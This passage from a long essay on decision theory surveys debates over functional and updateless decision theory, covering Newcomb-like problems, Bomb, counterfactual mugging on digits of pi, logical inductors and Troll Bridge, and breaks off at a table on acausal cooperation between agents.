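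The stakes are higher in his example, Bomb, where you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any future prediction.

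CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Under the prior, a policy of taking Left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning you to death, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

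In Yudkowsky and Soares's description of this reasoning, the FDT agent sees that box B is full, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines seeing that it is empty. Schwarz, who refereed an earlier version of their paper, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that, on the natural reading, if you take a box that you can see is empty, you get an empty box. The same reading implies that you burn if you take the box with the bomb.

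The researcher Abram Demski defends taking Left in a comment on MacAskill's post, without denying any of this. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Losing doesn't show that the bet was bad, and a policy of taking Left does better than one of taking Right in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He also argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without explaining how people come to face it. In Bomb, the explanation includes the predictor's error rate, and this supplies the prior.

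The comparison is flawed because a gambler can't take back a lost bet, while the person facing the bomb hasn't yet taken a box and can still live by paying $100. Justifying Left therefore requires showing that the odds before the prediction should govern a choice made after it, which is the point in dispute. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that taking one box in Newcomb's problem must be right if the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. Bomb makes the same assumption, but its agent already knows what the simulation did.

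MacAskill also objects to using the prior as a standard at all. Suppose that, according to your prior, you prefer avocado sandwiches, but you have since tasted both and learned that you prefer hummus. He thinks an agent that maximizes expected utility under the prior would choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like, so an updateless agent orders hummus. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy under the prior differs from the best act given what you see.

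### What the simulation sees

Whether they differ in Bomb depends on a detail that the story leaves out. A commenter on MacAskill's post asks whether the simulated person sees a bomb in Left. Because the boxes are open, you could adopt a policy of taking Left unless you see a bomb there. The results are:

| Policy | If the simulation sees no bomb | If the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take Left** | Burn once in 10²⁴ | Burn once in 10²⁴ |
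| **Take Left unless it holds a bomb** | Pay $100 once in 10²⁴ | Pay $100 almost always |
| **Always take Right** | Pay $100 always | Pay $100 always |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the policy in the middle row is clearly best. The simulated agent takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves Left empty. In the rare case she errs, you see the bomb and pay $100. So an updateless agent takes Right on seeing the bomb, as MacAskill recommends. His objection applies only if the predictor tested how you would respond to a bomb.

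The intuition in favor of Right may reflect doubts about MacAskill's story. A person who always takes Left and finds a bomb there is far more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have witnessed a one in a trillion trillion event. If she values her life at $10 million, a prior chance of more than 1 in 100,000 that the bomb would be there regardless of her choice makes Right the better policy. Few people could honestly put the chance below that. MacAskill can stipulate that the story is true, but it is hard to be sure that our intuitions reflect that.

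### Doing well as a type and choosing well

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box:

- **Commitment.** CDT and EDT agents would commit themselves to leaving it if they had the chance in advance. If that is rational, they argue, so is acting predictably as though you had done it.
- **Information.** An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so as not to see whether box B is full. Information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse.
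- **Utility.** FDT agents almost always find a full box, and the others almost always find an empty one.

They think the third argument gives the other two their force.

Suppose a blackmail victim can escape ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz denies that this shows which choice is rational, since the victim is already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He argues that the rarity of blackmail among refusers is a fact about how well a type of person does, and the victim isn't choosing a type.

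Which theory does better also depends on what one compares. Among people who see $1,000,000 in box B, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. Among everyone the predictor has assessed, those who follow FDT leave with far more, because they are much more likely to see the $1,000,000. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should count this greater chance of seeing the $1,000,000. But he considers it fairer to test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, and on that test selfish CDT agents usually do better. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

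An engineer might not choose FDT, because somebody could be rewarding CDT agents and punishing FDT agents. Schwarz points out that changing what an agent wants can bring the same benefits as FDT. A CDT agent that is too proud to give in will refuse to pay blackmailers, and twins who care about each other's prison sentences will cooperate. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

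In Schwarz's most unusual example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents. This is true if one compares only people who exist. The man's policy may well be best when judged by a prior that includes the chance of his never being born, but it seems odd for someone who is certain he exists to weigh that chance.

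According to a defense of FDT quoted by a commenter on Schwarz's post, the story doesn't specify whether the person receiving the blackmail letter is real or only a possibility the blackmailer considered. On this view, the person's own decision settles the question, because someone who refuses is very unlikely to be in the real situation. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

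### Binding oneself and acting as if bound

Critics can agree with much of the argument from commitment. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that anyone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so. Committing makes the predictor likely to fill the box, so in the example above the chance to do it would be worth up to $979,010. But Schwarz thinks that people who bind themselves turn their later selves into automatons, which carry out the plan without deciding anything. Someone who is still free to choose when the boxes arrive can't help fill the box by leaving $1,000 behind.

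Schwarz also rejects the premise about information. According to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, choosing after you learn something is always at least as good in expectation as choosing before. Schwarz calls that conclusion "clearly false". If he is right, wanting to avoid information before choosing isn't by itself a sign of irrationality.

MacAskill proposes judging everything, including acts, dispositions and rules, separately by its causal effects. Under this "Global CDT", refusing to pay the driver is the right act even though it is best to be someone who pays, so the best disposition can lead to a wrong act. Demski, who commented on a draft, argues that the best dispositions should lead to the best acts. He notes that CDT and EDT agents would both choose to use FDT in many later problems, while FDT would recommend keeping FDT.

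Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding oneself takes foresight and can be expensive, while an FDT agent acts as it would have committed to act. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly strap a bomb to his arm that would go off if he didn't pay the driver. He asks why his survival should depend on having a bomb when he could learn to make commitments and keep them. This is a good practical argument for learning to do so, and Schwarz could accept it. But it doesn't show that someone who never learned, and reaches the city by luck, has any reason to pay.

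*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests treating the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as a principle of decision theory. It claims that this gives exactly the same recommendations as the updateless theories and is much less counterintuitive. If so, a person facing the bomb would still have to take Left, but for a different kind of reason.

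Carlsmith thinks there may be little of substance left to argue about. Everybody agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and that one should commit to paying if one can. The remaining question is whether to call the payment in the city rational, or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. Carlsmith doubts that there are deep facts about what rationality requires, so he doesn't find that question very interesting. But the disagreement about what to do is real, because a person in the city must either pay or not.

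He doesn't consider violations of Guaranteed Payoffs a decisive objection, partly because the argument for taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem is so similar. A friend who can see into the opaque box will advise you to take both boxes, whatever she sees. If you take one box anyway, you are already declining to do what you would do if you knew more. An EDT agent can answer that her choice is evidence about the box's contents only until she looks inside, but she then has to accept that she would pay not to look.

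Carlsmith also gives an example of the harm that following the policy can do. Aliens will invade only if they predict that you won't press a button that destroys the world, and they have begun to invade. The policy of pressing may have been the best deterrent, but following it now would mean destroying the world to prevent something that has already happened. He notes that people who control nuclear weapons face a similar choice. He is also unsure which earlier point of view should select the policy. In his version of the mugging, which depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin, there may never have been a time when he knew about the predictor's offer but not the digit. He also wouldn't want to be bound by what he believed as a child. He worries that once he gives up the rule against choosing a certain loss, some point of view could justify almost any action.

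### Two copies with letters

Christiano suggests that some of the dispute is about what people value. In his example, pressing a button costs copy A $1 and gives copy B $2. Before the copies learn which one they are, each is equally likely to be A. A policy of pressing is then worth 1/2 × (−$1) + 1/2 × $2 = $0.50 to each, so both will press even if they are selfish.

Now A sees the letter "A". If A values a dollar for B at *w* times a dollar for itself, pressing is worth −1 + 2*w*. A selfish copy has *w* = 0 and stops pressing. A copy that cares about both equally has *w* = 1 and still presses, whether or not it updates. At *w* = 1/2, A is indifferent. Christiano thinks the copies are unusually well placed to agree to value each other's welfare, because they start out identical and the fair terms are obvious. His solution resembles Schwarz's in that both get the cooperative choice by changing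 what the agent wants.

In the mugging, the same calculation gives −100 + 10,000*w*, so someone should pay if she values a dollar for the version of herself whose coin landed heads at more than one cent of her own money. But B exists, and the heads version apparently does not. One can be generous to a copy who has had a different experience and still see no reason to help a person who never existed. DiGiovanni sees no such reason, because he denies that the other result of a coin toss still matters.

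Christiano suspects that the trouble comes from the word "exist". Suppose the predictor finds out what you would do on tails by running a model of you being asked for $100. Then a version of you is asked whichever way the coin lands, and you can't tell from the request whether you are the real person or the model. If you care only about the real person's money, you have a reason to pay even after updating.

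This argument fails for selfish people, as a commenter on MacAskill's post points out using the version of Bomb in which the simulation also sees the bomb. If you are the simulation, you will stop existing once you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, taking Left will kill you. So if you care only about whichever one you are, you should take Right. The commenter adds that UDT can't represent this preference, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and these don't mark anyone as "me". He considers this a limitation for people but not for an AI, which its designers needn't make selfish. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first agrees, but sees no argument against her if she says she never made that commitment.

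## Whether conclusions reached by reasoning must be set aside too

An agent can learn a fact by observing it or by working it out. An updateless agent leaves its observations out when it compares policies, but it can't leave out its reasoning, because comparing policies takes reasoning. This causes trouble when the agent could learn the same fact either way. In Christiano's calculator bet, the agent avoided counting the evidence twice by keeping its probability for X at 50% after it saw the display. If the agent had proved X instead, it would be much less clear that it should still use 50%.

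### What to write where the calculator said "odd"

Vladimir Nesov, who also devised counterfactual mugging, posed a thought experiment about this in 2011. You are taking an exam that asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to evaluate. You consider even and odd equally likely. You type Q into an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", so you become 99% sure that Q is even and write "even" as your answer.

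A trustworthy predictor then asks you about the case in which the same calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, displayed "odd" instead. In that case, she will write on the exam sheet whatever you tell her to. Should you tell her to write "even"?

You are 99% sure that Q is even, so "even" seems the obvious answer. But the two instructions lead to these results:

| Q | Display | Probability | You tell her "even" | You tell her "odd" |
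|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | "Even" | 49.5% | Right | Right |
| **Even** | "Odd" | 0.5% | Right | Wrong |
| **Odd** | "Even" | 0.5% | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Odd** | "Odd" | 49.5% | Wrong | Right |

If you tell her "even", every sheet has the same answer, and the answers are right only 50% of the time. If you tell her "odd", each sheet agrees with its own calculator, and 99% of the answers are right.

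A commenter objected that Q is the same number in both cases, so exactly one of the two displays is right, and yours probably is. But the commenter didn't conclude that you should say "even". If Q is even, the "odd" display is rare, so your instruction affects only 1% of cases. If Q is odd, it affects 99% of them. Weighted by your updated beliefs, the two instructions are equally good, because 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. An "odd" display is evidence at 99 to 1 that Q is odd, and your own display is equally strong evidence that Q is even, so the two cancel.

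Whether you may count both displays depends on how the predictor decides whom to ask. The commenter assumed that the predictor visits a case at random and copies its answer onto the sheets in cases with the opposite display. She finds a correct display 99% of the time, and then every sheet is right, so copying does as well as leaving the sheets alone. In Nesov's version, she asks only people whose display says "even", so copying always means writing "even", which is right half the time.

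Another commenter imagined that two physicists had worked out the parity of Q long ago and locked the answer in a safe, so the parity was plainly the same in both cases. Someone who sees "even" wants "even" written in the other case, and someone who sees "odd" wants "odd" written there. Each would overrule the other by the same argument. If both succeeded, each sheet would contradict its own calculator, and 99% of the answers would be wrong.

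Nesov used the example to contrast *observational knowledge* with *logical knowledge*. Observational knowledge, such as what you learn from the display, guides you well only in cases that contain that observation. Logical knowledge, which you get by thinking, seems to apply everywhere, but Nesov asked whether some of what we consider logical knowledge might also fail to apply in some hypothetical cases.

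One reply was that all knowledge resembles the calculator's display, because even working out whether 2 + 2 is even relies on a brain, which can malfunction as a calculator can. If a different version of you had got a different answer, you would still want his sheet to match it. Nesov partly agreed, but answered that even thinking about your own errors requires some reasoning procedure, and that logic belongs at the level where you simply carry the procedure out.

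The possibility of error doesn't fully explain the puzzle, which remains even if the calculator is perfect. A perfect calculator displays "odd" only if Q is odd, so, judged by the prior, telling the predictor "odd" makes every answer right, while telling it "even" makes half of them right. But if Q is even, a perfect calculator could display "odd" only if arithmetic were different. The same difficulty arises when an agent has proved its conclusion.

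### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives you $10,000 provided it predicts that you would pay $100 if the digit were even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks you for the $100. An agent that keeps its prior of 1/2 for "even" values a policy of paying at $4,950 and pays, while one that updates on the digit refuses.

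The predictor can find out how you would respond to a coin landing tails by running your program with "tails" as its input, but if she uses a digit of pi instead, your program may calculate the digit itself. Suppose it does, and pays only if the digit is odd. The predictor asks about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. If she runs the program unchanged, it pays, but she wants to know what it would do if the digit were even. In Nesov's account, she edits the program so that the step that calculates the digit's parity gives "even". The edited program refuses to pay, so she doesn't award the $10,000.

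A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. She would then have to determine what Nesov would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that neither this question nor the same question about a digit of pi has an objective answer, because the result depends on how the predictor's program changes the number's parity. An agent that knew her program would rewrite itself to get the reward, so no decision procedure would leave itself unchanged in every such problem. If the predictor only works out what an agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, there is an objective answer, because she can run the agent's program with that message as input.

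Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. Your knowledge of one distant digit enters your reasoning at a single point, so the predictor can find and change it. Your knowledge that 1 is odd affects almost everything you think about numbers, so changing it is much harder. This explains why the digit of pi seems more natural, but not how to make the harder change.

According to a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the problem is undefined for any agent that checks the digit. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it correctly can't find that it is even, so there is nothing for it to do in that case. If the agent doesn't check, the predictor can lie to it and see how it responds. In a related discussion, someone suggested that "the billionth digit is even" differs from "1 = 0" in the length of its disproof. The predictor might find a short proof of what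 the agent would do if the digit were even, long before finding a proof that the digit is odd. On that account, whether the mugging makes sense depends on how much calculation the parties can do.

The commenter who asked about 0 also suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require supposing mathematics could have been different. If the predictor edits programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or its own program has been edited. It therefore doesn't know the digit and should act accordingly. Only an agent that cares about the real agent's money has this reason to pay, as in the coin version where you might be the predictor's model.

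The drawback of paying is easier to see when the fact is simpler. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent that can bet on digits of pi, and wants its later choices to agree with its earlier ones, seems to need an unchanging "logical prior". It would then keep paying even when the parity of the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Abram Demski describes a version in which the predictor returns a week later and asks for another $100 for the same coin toss. The prior still gives each result a probability of 1/2, so an updateless agent pays again. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for one toss, and under its prior the policy still looks worth $4,950 a week.

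### An agent that can work out its predictor's answer

An agent profits from a mugging only if it ignores something it knows. Knowing more also costs the agent money in *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent would otherwise handle Newcomb's problem well. Here it simulates the predictor, finds out whether she has filled the opaque box, and sees that taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but she can foresee this reasoning, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that took only the opaque box could have had $1,000,000.

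The fast program in Dai's prisoner's dilemma loses its link to the slow one in the same way, by calculating rather than by observing.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits Drescher with the problem and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model of it. The paper gives two versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger set that can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box if she finds a proof that the agent will take only that box.

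- **The agent trusts the predictor.** The predictor searches PA with no limit, and the agent searches ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can't follow her whole search, but it can prove that whatever she proves about it will be true. It can also prove that she will eventually find out what it does. It therefore proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000, and takes one box.
- **The agent simulates the predictor.** The predictor searches ZFC up to a fixed length, and the agent searches PA with no limit. The agent can go through her whole search and prove whether the box is full. If it is full, taking both boxes provably brings $1,001,000, and if it is empty, $1,000. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor proves this and leaves the box empty.

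A comment on the post points out that in the version where the agent fails, the agent's axioms can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds the agent's reasoning worrying, because it proves that taking one box would yield nothing.

Nesov suggested that the agent could decline to simulate the predictor and decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor would have a chance to work out what the agent will do. A critic noted that this changes the problem. A predictor can follow simple reasoning but not a long simulation, so the agent's payoff depends on how it decides as well as what it decides. Another participant argued that an accurate simulation of the predictor would also reveal the agent's own choice. If so, the agent had in effect already decided, and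 the useful question is what it should have decided before running the simulation.

Being easy to predict can also be an advantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a game by Slepnev in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. If the human writes 9, the agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever its simulation showed, the human's best choice would also be 5. The agent therefore gets 1 instead of 5 because it bases its choice on what it has worked out.

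### Two propositions and a losing bet

An agent can also lose money on a proof when there is no predictor. An example added in 2026 to the discussion of Christiano's calculator bet involves two mathematical propositions, Y1 and Y2. You think each has an independent 1/2 chance of being true, so the chance that both are true is 1/4. You try to prove Y1 and succeed, which raises that chance to 1/2, but you don't have time to try Y2.

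There are N copies of you, where N is large. Half tried to prove Y1 and half tried to prove Y2, and every copy whose proposition was true found a proof. Any copy with a proof can now bet that both propositions are true. You care about the copies' total winnings, and you expect every copy with a proof to choose as you do.

If both propositions are true, all N copies have proofs and all of them win the bet. If Y2 is false, only the N/2 copies who proved Y1 can bet, and they lose. The bet therefore seems to involve twice as many people when it wins as when it loses, and at even odds on Y2 you are willing to risk up to $2 to win $1. The prior gives a different result:

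| | Probability | Copies that bet | Total if each risks $2 to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both true** | 1/4 | N | +$N |
| **Only Y1 true** | 1/4 | N/2 | −$N |
| **Only Y2 true** | 1/4 | N/2 | −$N |
| **Neither true** | 1/4 | 0 | $0 |

The group loses $N/4 on average, or 25 cents for each copy. Under the prior, a copy should risk at most $1 to win $1. The agent leaves out the world where only Y2 is true, because its own proof rules that world out. But in that world other copies lose by following the same policy.

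A bookmaker can exploit this. He offers every copy one bet before it tries to find a proof and another if it succeeds:

| | Both true | Only your proposition true | Your proposition false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet before the proof** | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| **Bet after the proof** | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | Not offered |
| **Total** | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

The bet before the proof gains 2.5 cents on average, so the agent accepts it. After the proof, the agent believes that twice as many copies bet when both propositions are true. It values the new bet in proportion to 2 × $0.70 − $1.20 = +$0.20, and accepts that too. Together, the two bets never make money, and they break even only if the agent's proposition is false. If the bookmaker charged one cent for the first bet, the agent would still accept it and would be sure to lose money overall.

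A reply in the discussion notes that this is almost the same as Conitzer's Dutch book, with proving Y1 or Y2 in place of waking in a white or black room. Another argues that the agent's use of a proof makes no difference. The numbers would be the same if the propositions were independent claims about two physical constants and the proofs were conclusive experiments. According to this reply, the agent is mistaken about which copies it is linked to. An agent that considers itself linked only to copies who proved the same proposition expects N/2 of them to bet, whether the bet is a winning or losing one, and correctly risks at most $1.

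The reply shows that updating on a proof doesn't by itself cause the loss, but it doesn't give a general rule for choosing which links to count. In the proof example, the agent bets correctly if it considers itself linked to fewer copies. In the version of the calculator bet where copies that see "false" may bet too, it bets correctly only if it considers itself linked to more copies, including those with the opposite display. The agent would already have to know which bets were good ex ante to know which links to count.

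The example's author also thinks the case against updating on proofs is weaker than the case against updating on observations. The case against updating on proofs requires links between people who have proved different things, and such situations are rarer than unreliable evidence about mathematics. The lottery with copies, where an agent makes winning seem likely by planning to create more copies of itself, doesn't seem to have a purely logical counterpart.

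Another participant in the discussion asked whether a person who stops updating can still learn more mathematics and think of new hypotheses, or must freeze those probabilities too. She can't freeze all of them, because she has to calculate something to evaluate any policy.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

In a 2024 exchange with the researcher Martín Soto, a commenter proposed that an agent should update on whatever it computes and stay updateless about whatever it observes. Such an agent would still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that the commenter expects to be common, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. However, it would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depended on a digit it had computed. The commenter accepts this because there is no obvious reason why such muggings should be common.

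An agent that simulates its predictor also does badly under this proposal. It updates on the result of the simulation, takes both boxes and gets $999,000 less than an agent that the predictor expects to take only one.

It isn't quite true, either, that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Suppose that it can work out the parity of a digit of pi in advance. With probability *m* it will meet a predictor who runs a counterfactual mugging on that digit, and otherwise it will enter a quiz that pays $100 for naming the parity correctly. Knowing the answer is worth $50 in the quiz, since the agent could have guessed. In the mugging, an agent that hasn't done the calculation learns the parity from the predictor, which counts as an observation. It therefore pays, and by the prior this policy is worth $4,950. An agent that has done the calculation refuses, so the mugging is worth nothing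 to it. It does better not to know the digit if

4,950*m* > 50(1 − *m*),

that is, whenever *m* is more than 1%. The commenter's reply would be that *m* is much smaller than that in practice. An agent that did expect a mugging could also commit itself beforehand, for instance by building another agent that would pay. Soto answers that it would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

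Soto also doubts that the line between observation and computation is sharp. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths that depend only on meaning or logic from those that depend on experience. The commenter finds this line clear enough for an agent with a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations. Whatever arrives through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent calculates internally is a computation.

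That definition is precise, but it gives strange results for Nesov's exam. The calculator's verdict arrives through the channel, so the agent doesn't update on it when choosing what to write in the other case. If an engineer built the same unreliable calculator into the agent's processor, its verdict would count as a computation and the agent would have to update on it, even though the calculator would be just as unreliable as before. Dai's numbered copies raised the same problem about where a fact is stored.

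### Choosing a policy before thinking for long

Another approach lets the agent decide early how it will use what it works out later. It relies on a *logical inductor*, an algorithm Garrabrant helped develop that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The algorithm works like a market in which simple trading programs buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a particular statement is true, and the price of a share is the statement's probability. It sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price for "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" may still be near 50 cents after a short run, but it will be close to $1 after a long enough one.

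Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes running the inductor for a short time, *f*(*n*), and using its probabilities to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for the full time, *n*, and gives the results to the policy, which returns an action. The later conclusions are inputs to the policy, as the copies' numbers are in UDT1.1. Demski suggests that *f*(*n*) could be the logarithm of *n*. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that runs the inductor for about a million steps would choose its policy using the probabilities at step 20. *Predictable Exploration* calls the method "a hackish version of logical updatelessness".

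In a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute in the early stage. At that stage both parities still look possible, so paying looks like a good policy, and the agent follows it after computing the digit.

The method also handles an agent that can simulate its predictor. Suppose the predictor runs an inductor for less time than the agent does, but long enough to work out which policy the agent chose. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know the prediction, and it expects the predictor to respond to that policy. It therefore chooses a policy of taking one box and follows it even after its longer run reveals the prediction.

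In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if she predicts that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it selects its policy before it can infer that it exists, it should choose to plant them. But if its axioms already describe itself, or include data from its senses, even the early inductor can infer that the agent exists, and the agent loses its reason to plant.

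The method fails in a problem called *Troll Bridge*. Demski's agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it during one of these experiments, but not otherwise. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0.

Suppose the early inductor had a proof that crossing leads to 0. The agent would select a policy of staying put, so it could cross only as an experiment, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stays put, although crossing would have been safe. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because the early inductor will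 eventually find the proof as long as *f*(*n*) keeps growing. Christiano doubts that the argument works, and Demski agrees that it needs more careful checking.

A more general weakness is that the method doesn't specify how early the agent should choose its policy. If the inductor has run too briefly, its probabilities and the resulting policy are close to nonsense, but if it has run too long, it has already determined the digit. Demski calls the method a dirty trick for this reason, though he argues that it solves more problems at once than any other dirty trick he knows. He also grants that the agent can't change its policy after choosing it, so it can't keep thinking about which policy would be best.

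Stuart Armstrong asked why the agent shouldn't just commit to ignoring the result of the coin. Demski replied that this works as a special case, but information doesn't always divide neatly into what one wants to ignore and what one wants to use. Choosing a policy covers both kinds, because it settles how to react to each piece of information. Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could choose how to use the early one. Soto answered that adding stages protects more against knowing too much, but also gives more power to a stage that knows very little. He thinks no general method can find the right point, because one could identify the information one shouldn't use only by having already thought about it or by having been lucky with one's prior.

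### Soto's trade-off

Soto believes that every theory of this kind must choose, for each fact an agent might learn, whether the agent should update on it. An agent that learns the parity of a digit can use it in many situations, including some it can't foresee. But if its later actions depend on the parity, the version of it that would have found the other parity can no longer rely on its cooperation. There are countless intermediate theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto concludes that no way of choosing which facts to update on is best for every prior.

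Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of ignoring some of it. If the decision doesn't depend on some of the facts, the agent is being updateless about them.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in a description of agents that refuse to learn or fear information. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant unless somebody is perversely punishing it for what it knows. It learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, which keeps the information from harming it.

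Yudkowsky is right about the quiz and mugging example. An updateless agent can adopt the policy of using the digit in the quiz and paying in the mugging, then safely work out the digit and get the full benefit of both. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, and says the trade-off he means is about whether an action should depend on a given fact. The agent has to decide that from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently. They can then come into conflict if each rushes to commit before thinking about the others.

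Yudkowsky's reply is also easier to apply to observations than to calculations. An agent can compare every policy for a coin toss without finding out how the coin landed. If it compares policies for a digit of pi, it may compute the digit in the process, unless it stops early and relies on worse estimates of everything else. An agent that stops too early may also follow a bad policy indefinitely, because it never uses later conclusions to correct the prior it used to choose that policy. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments for this reason, though he acknowledges that other agents could exploit agents that update.

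Another writer on updateless theories describes the choice as one of how much to forget. An agent that forgets everything can't calculate a policy, so it must keep some knowledge. Choosing what to keep amounts to choosing which more ignorant agent's advice to follow. But the agent makes that choice using what it knows now, so if it already knows that the digit is even, it may prefer the advice of an agent that would tell it not to pay.

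## Private information between agents with different goals

The copies in Dai's $10 game and the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem all wanted the same thing. When linked agents have different goals, each also has private information about what it values and how strong its bargaining position is. An agent can use this information to tell whether a plan that is good for everyone ex ante will turn out well or badly for it.

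### One compromise for agents with different values

Oesterheld applies Hofstadter's superrationality to agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other. These agents may still care about what happens in each other's region. In one of his examples, a woman cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. One of those agents may care mainly about art but live in a region with plenty of art and a lot of suffering, which that agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

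In a fully symmetrical version, each linked agent can either gain *b* for its own values or give *c* to each of *k* randomly chosen agents. If they all help, each agent is chosen *k* times on average and expects to receive *kc*. Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* is more than *b*, and an agent's own values get no special weight.

Real agents have different resources and opportunities, so it is less clear what one agent's help implies about another's. Oesterheld proposes that all the linked agents maximize the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their utilities. He argues that no agent should give extra weight to its own values. An agent that did would keep a benefit of *x* for itself rather than give another agent slightly more than *x*. The others would do the same, and all of them would miss out on the larger benefits.

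Some weights that seem neutral are also unattractive to some agents. Suppose a beggar and a millionaire each scale their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then maximize the sum. The millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's goals and gets little in return, so she has no reason to join the compromise. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, but that gain depends on what the agents know when they calculate it.

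### Two agents and a cake machine

Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents whose reasoning about such compromises is perfectly correlated. Agent 1 values a unit of strawberry cake at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, and agent 2 values them the other way around. Tomorrow they will share control of a distant machine that makes only one flavor, but they don't yet know which. Each will press one of two buttons, sending either one unit of cake to itself or 1.2 units to the other agent.

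On day one the agents' positions are symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. With equal weights, whoever prefers the machine's flavor will get all the cake. If the flavor is vanilla, agent 2 gets one unit from itself and 1.2 from agent 1, worth 4.4 in total, while agent 1 gets nothing.

On day two they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 now knows that it will get nothing under the plan, although it could have 1 by sending cake to itself. Oesterheld suggests that doubling agent 1's weight might now seem more natural. With those weights, each agent sends its cake to the other. If the two flavors were equally likely at the start, the results are:

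| | Agent who prefers the other flavor | Agent who prefers this flavor | Average for each agent, judged on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
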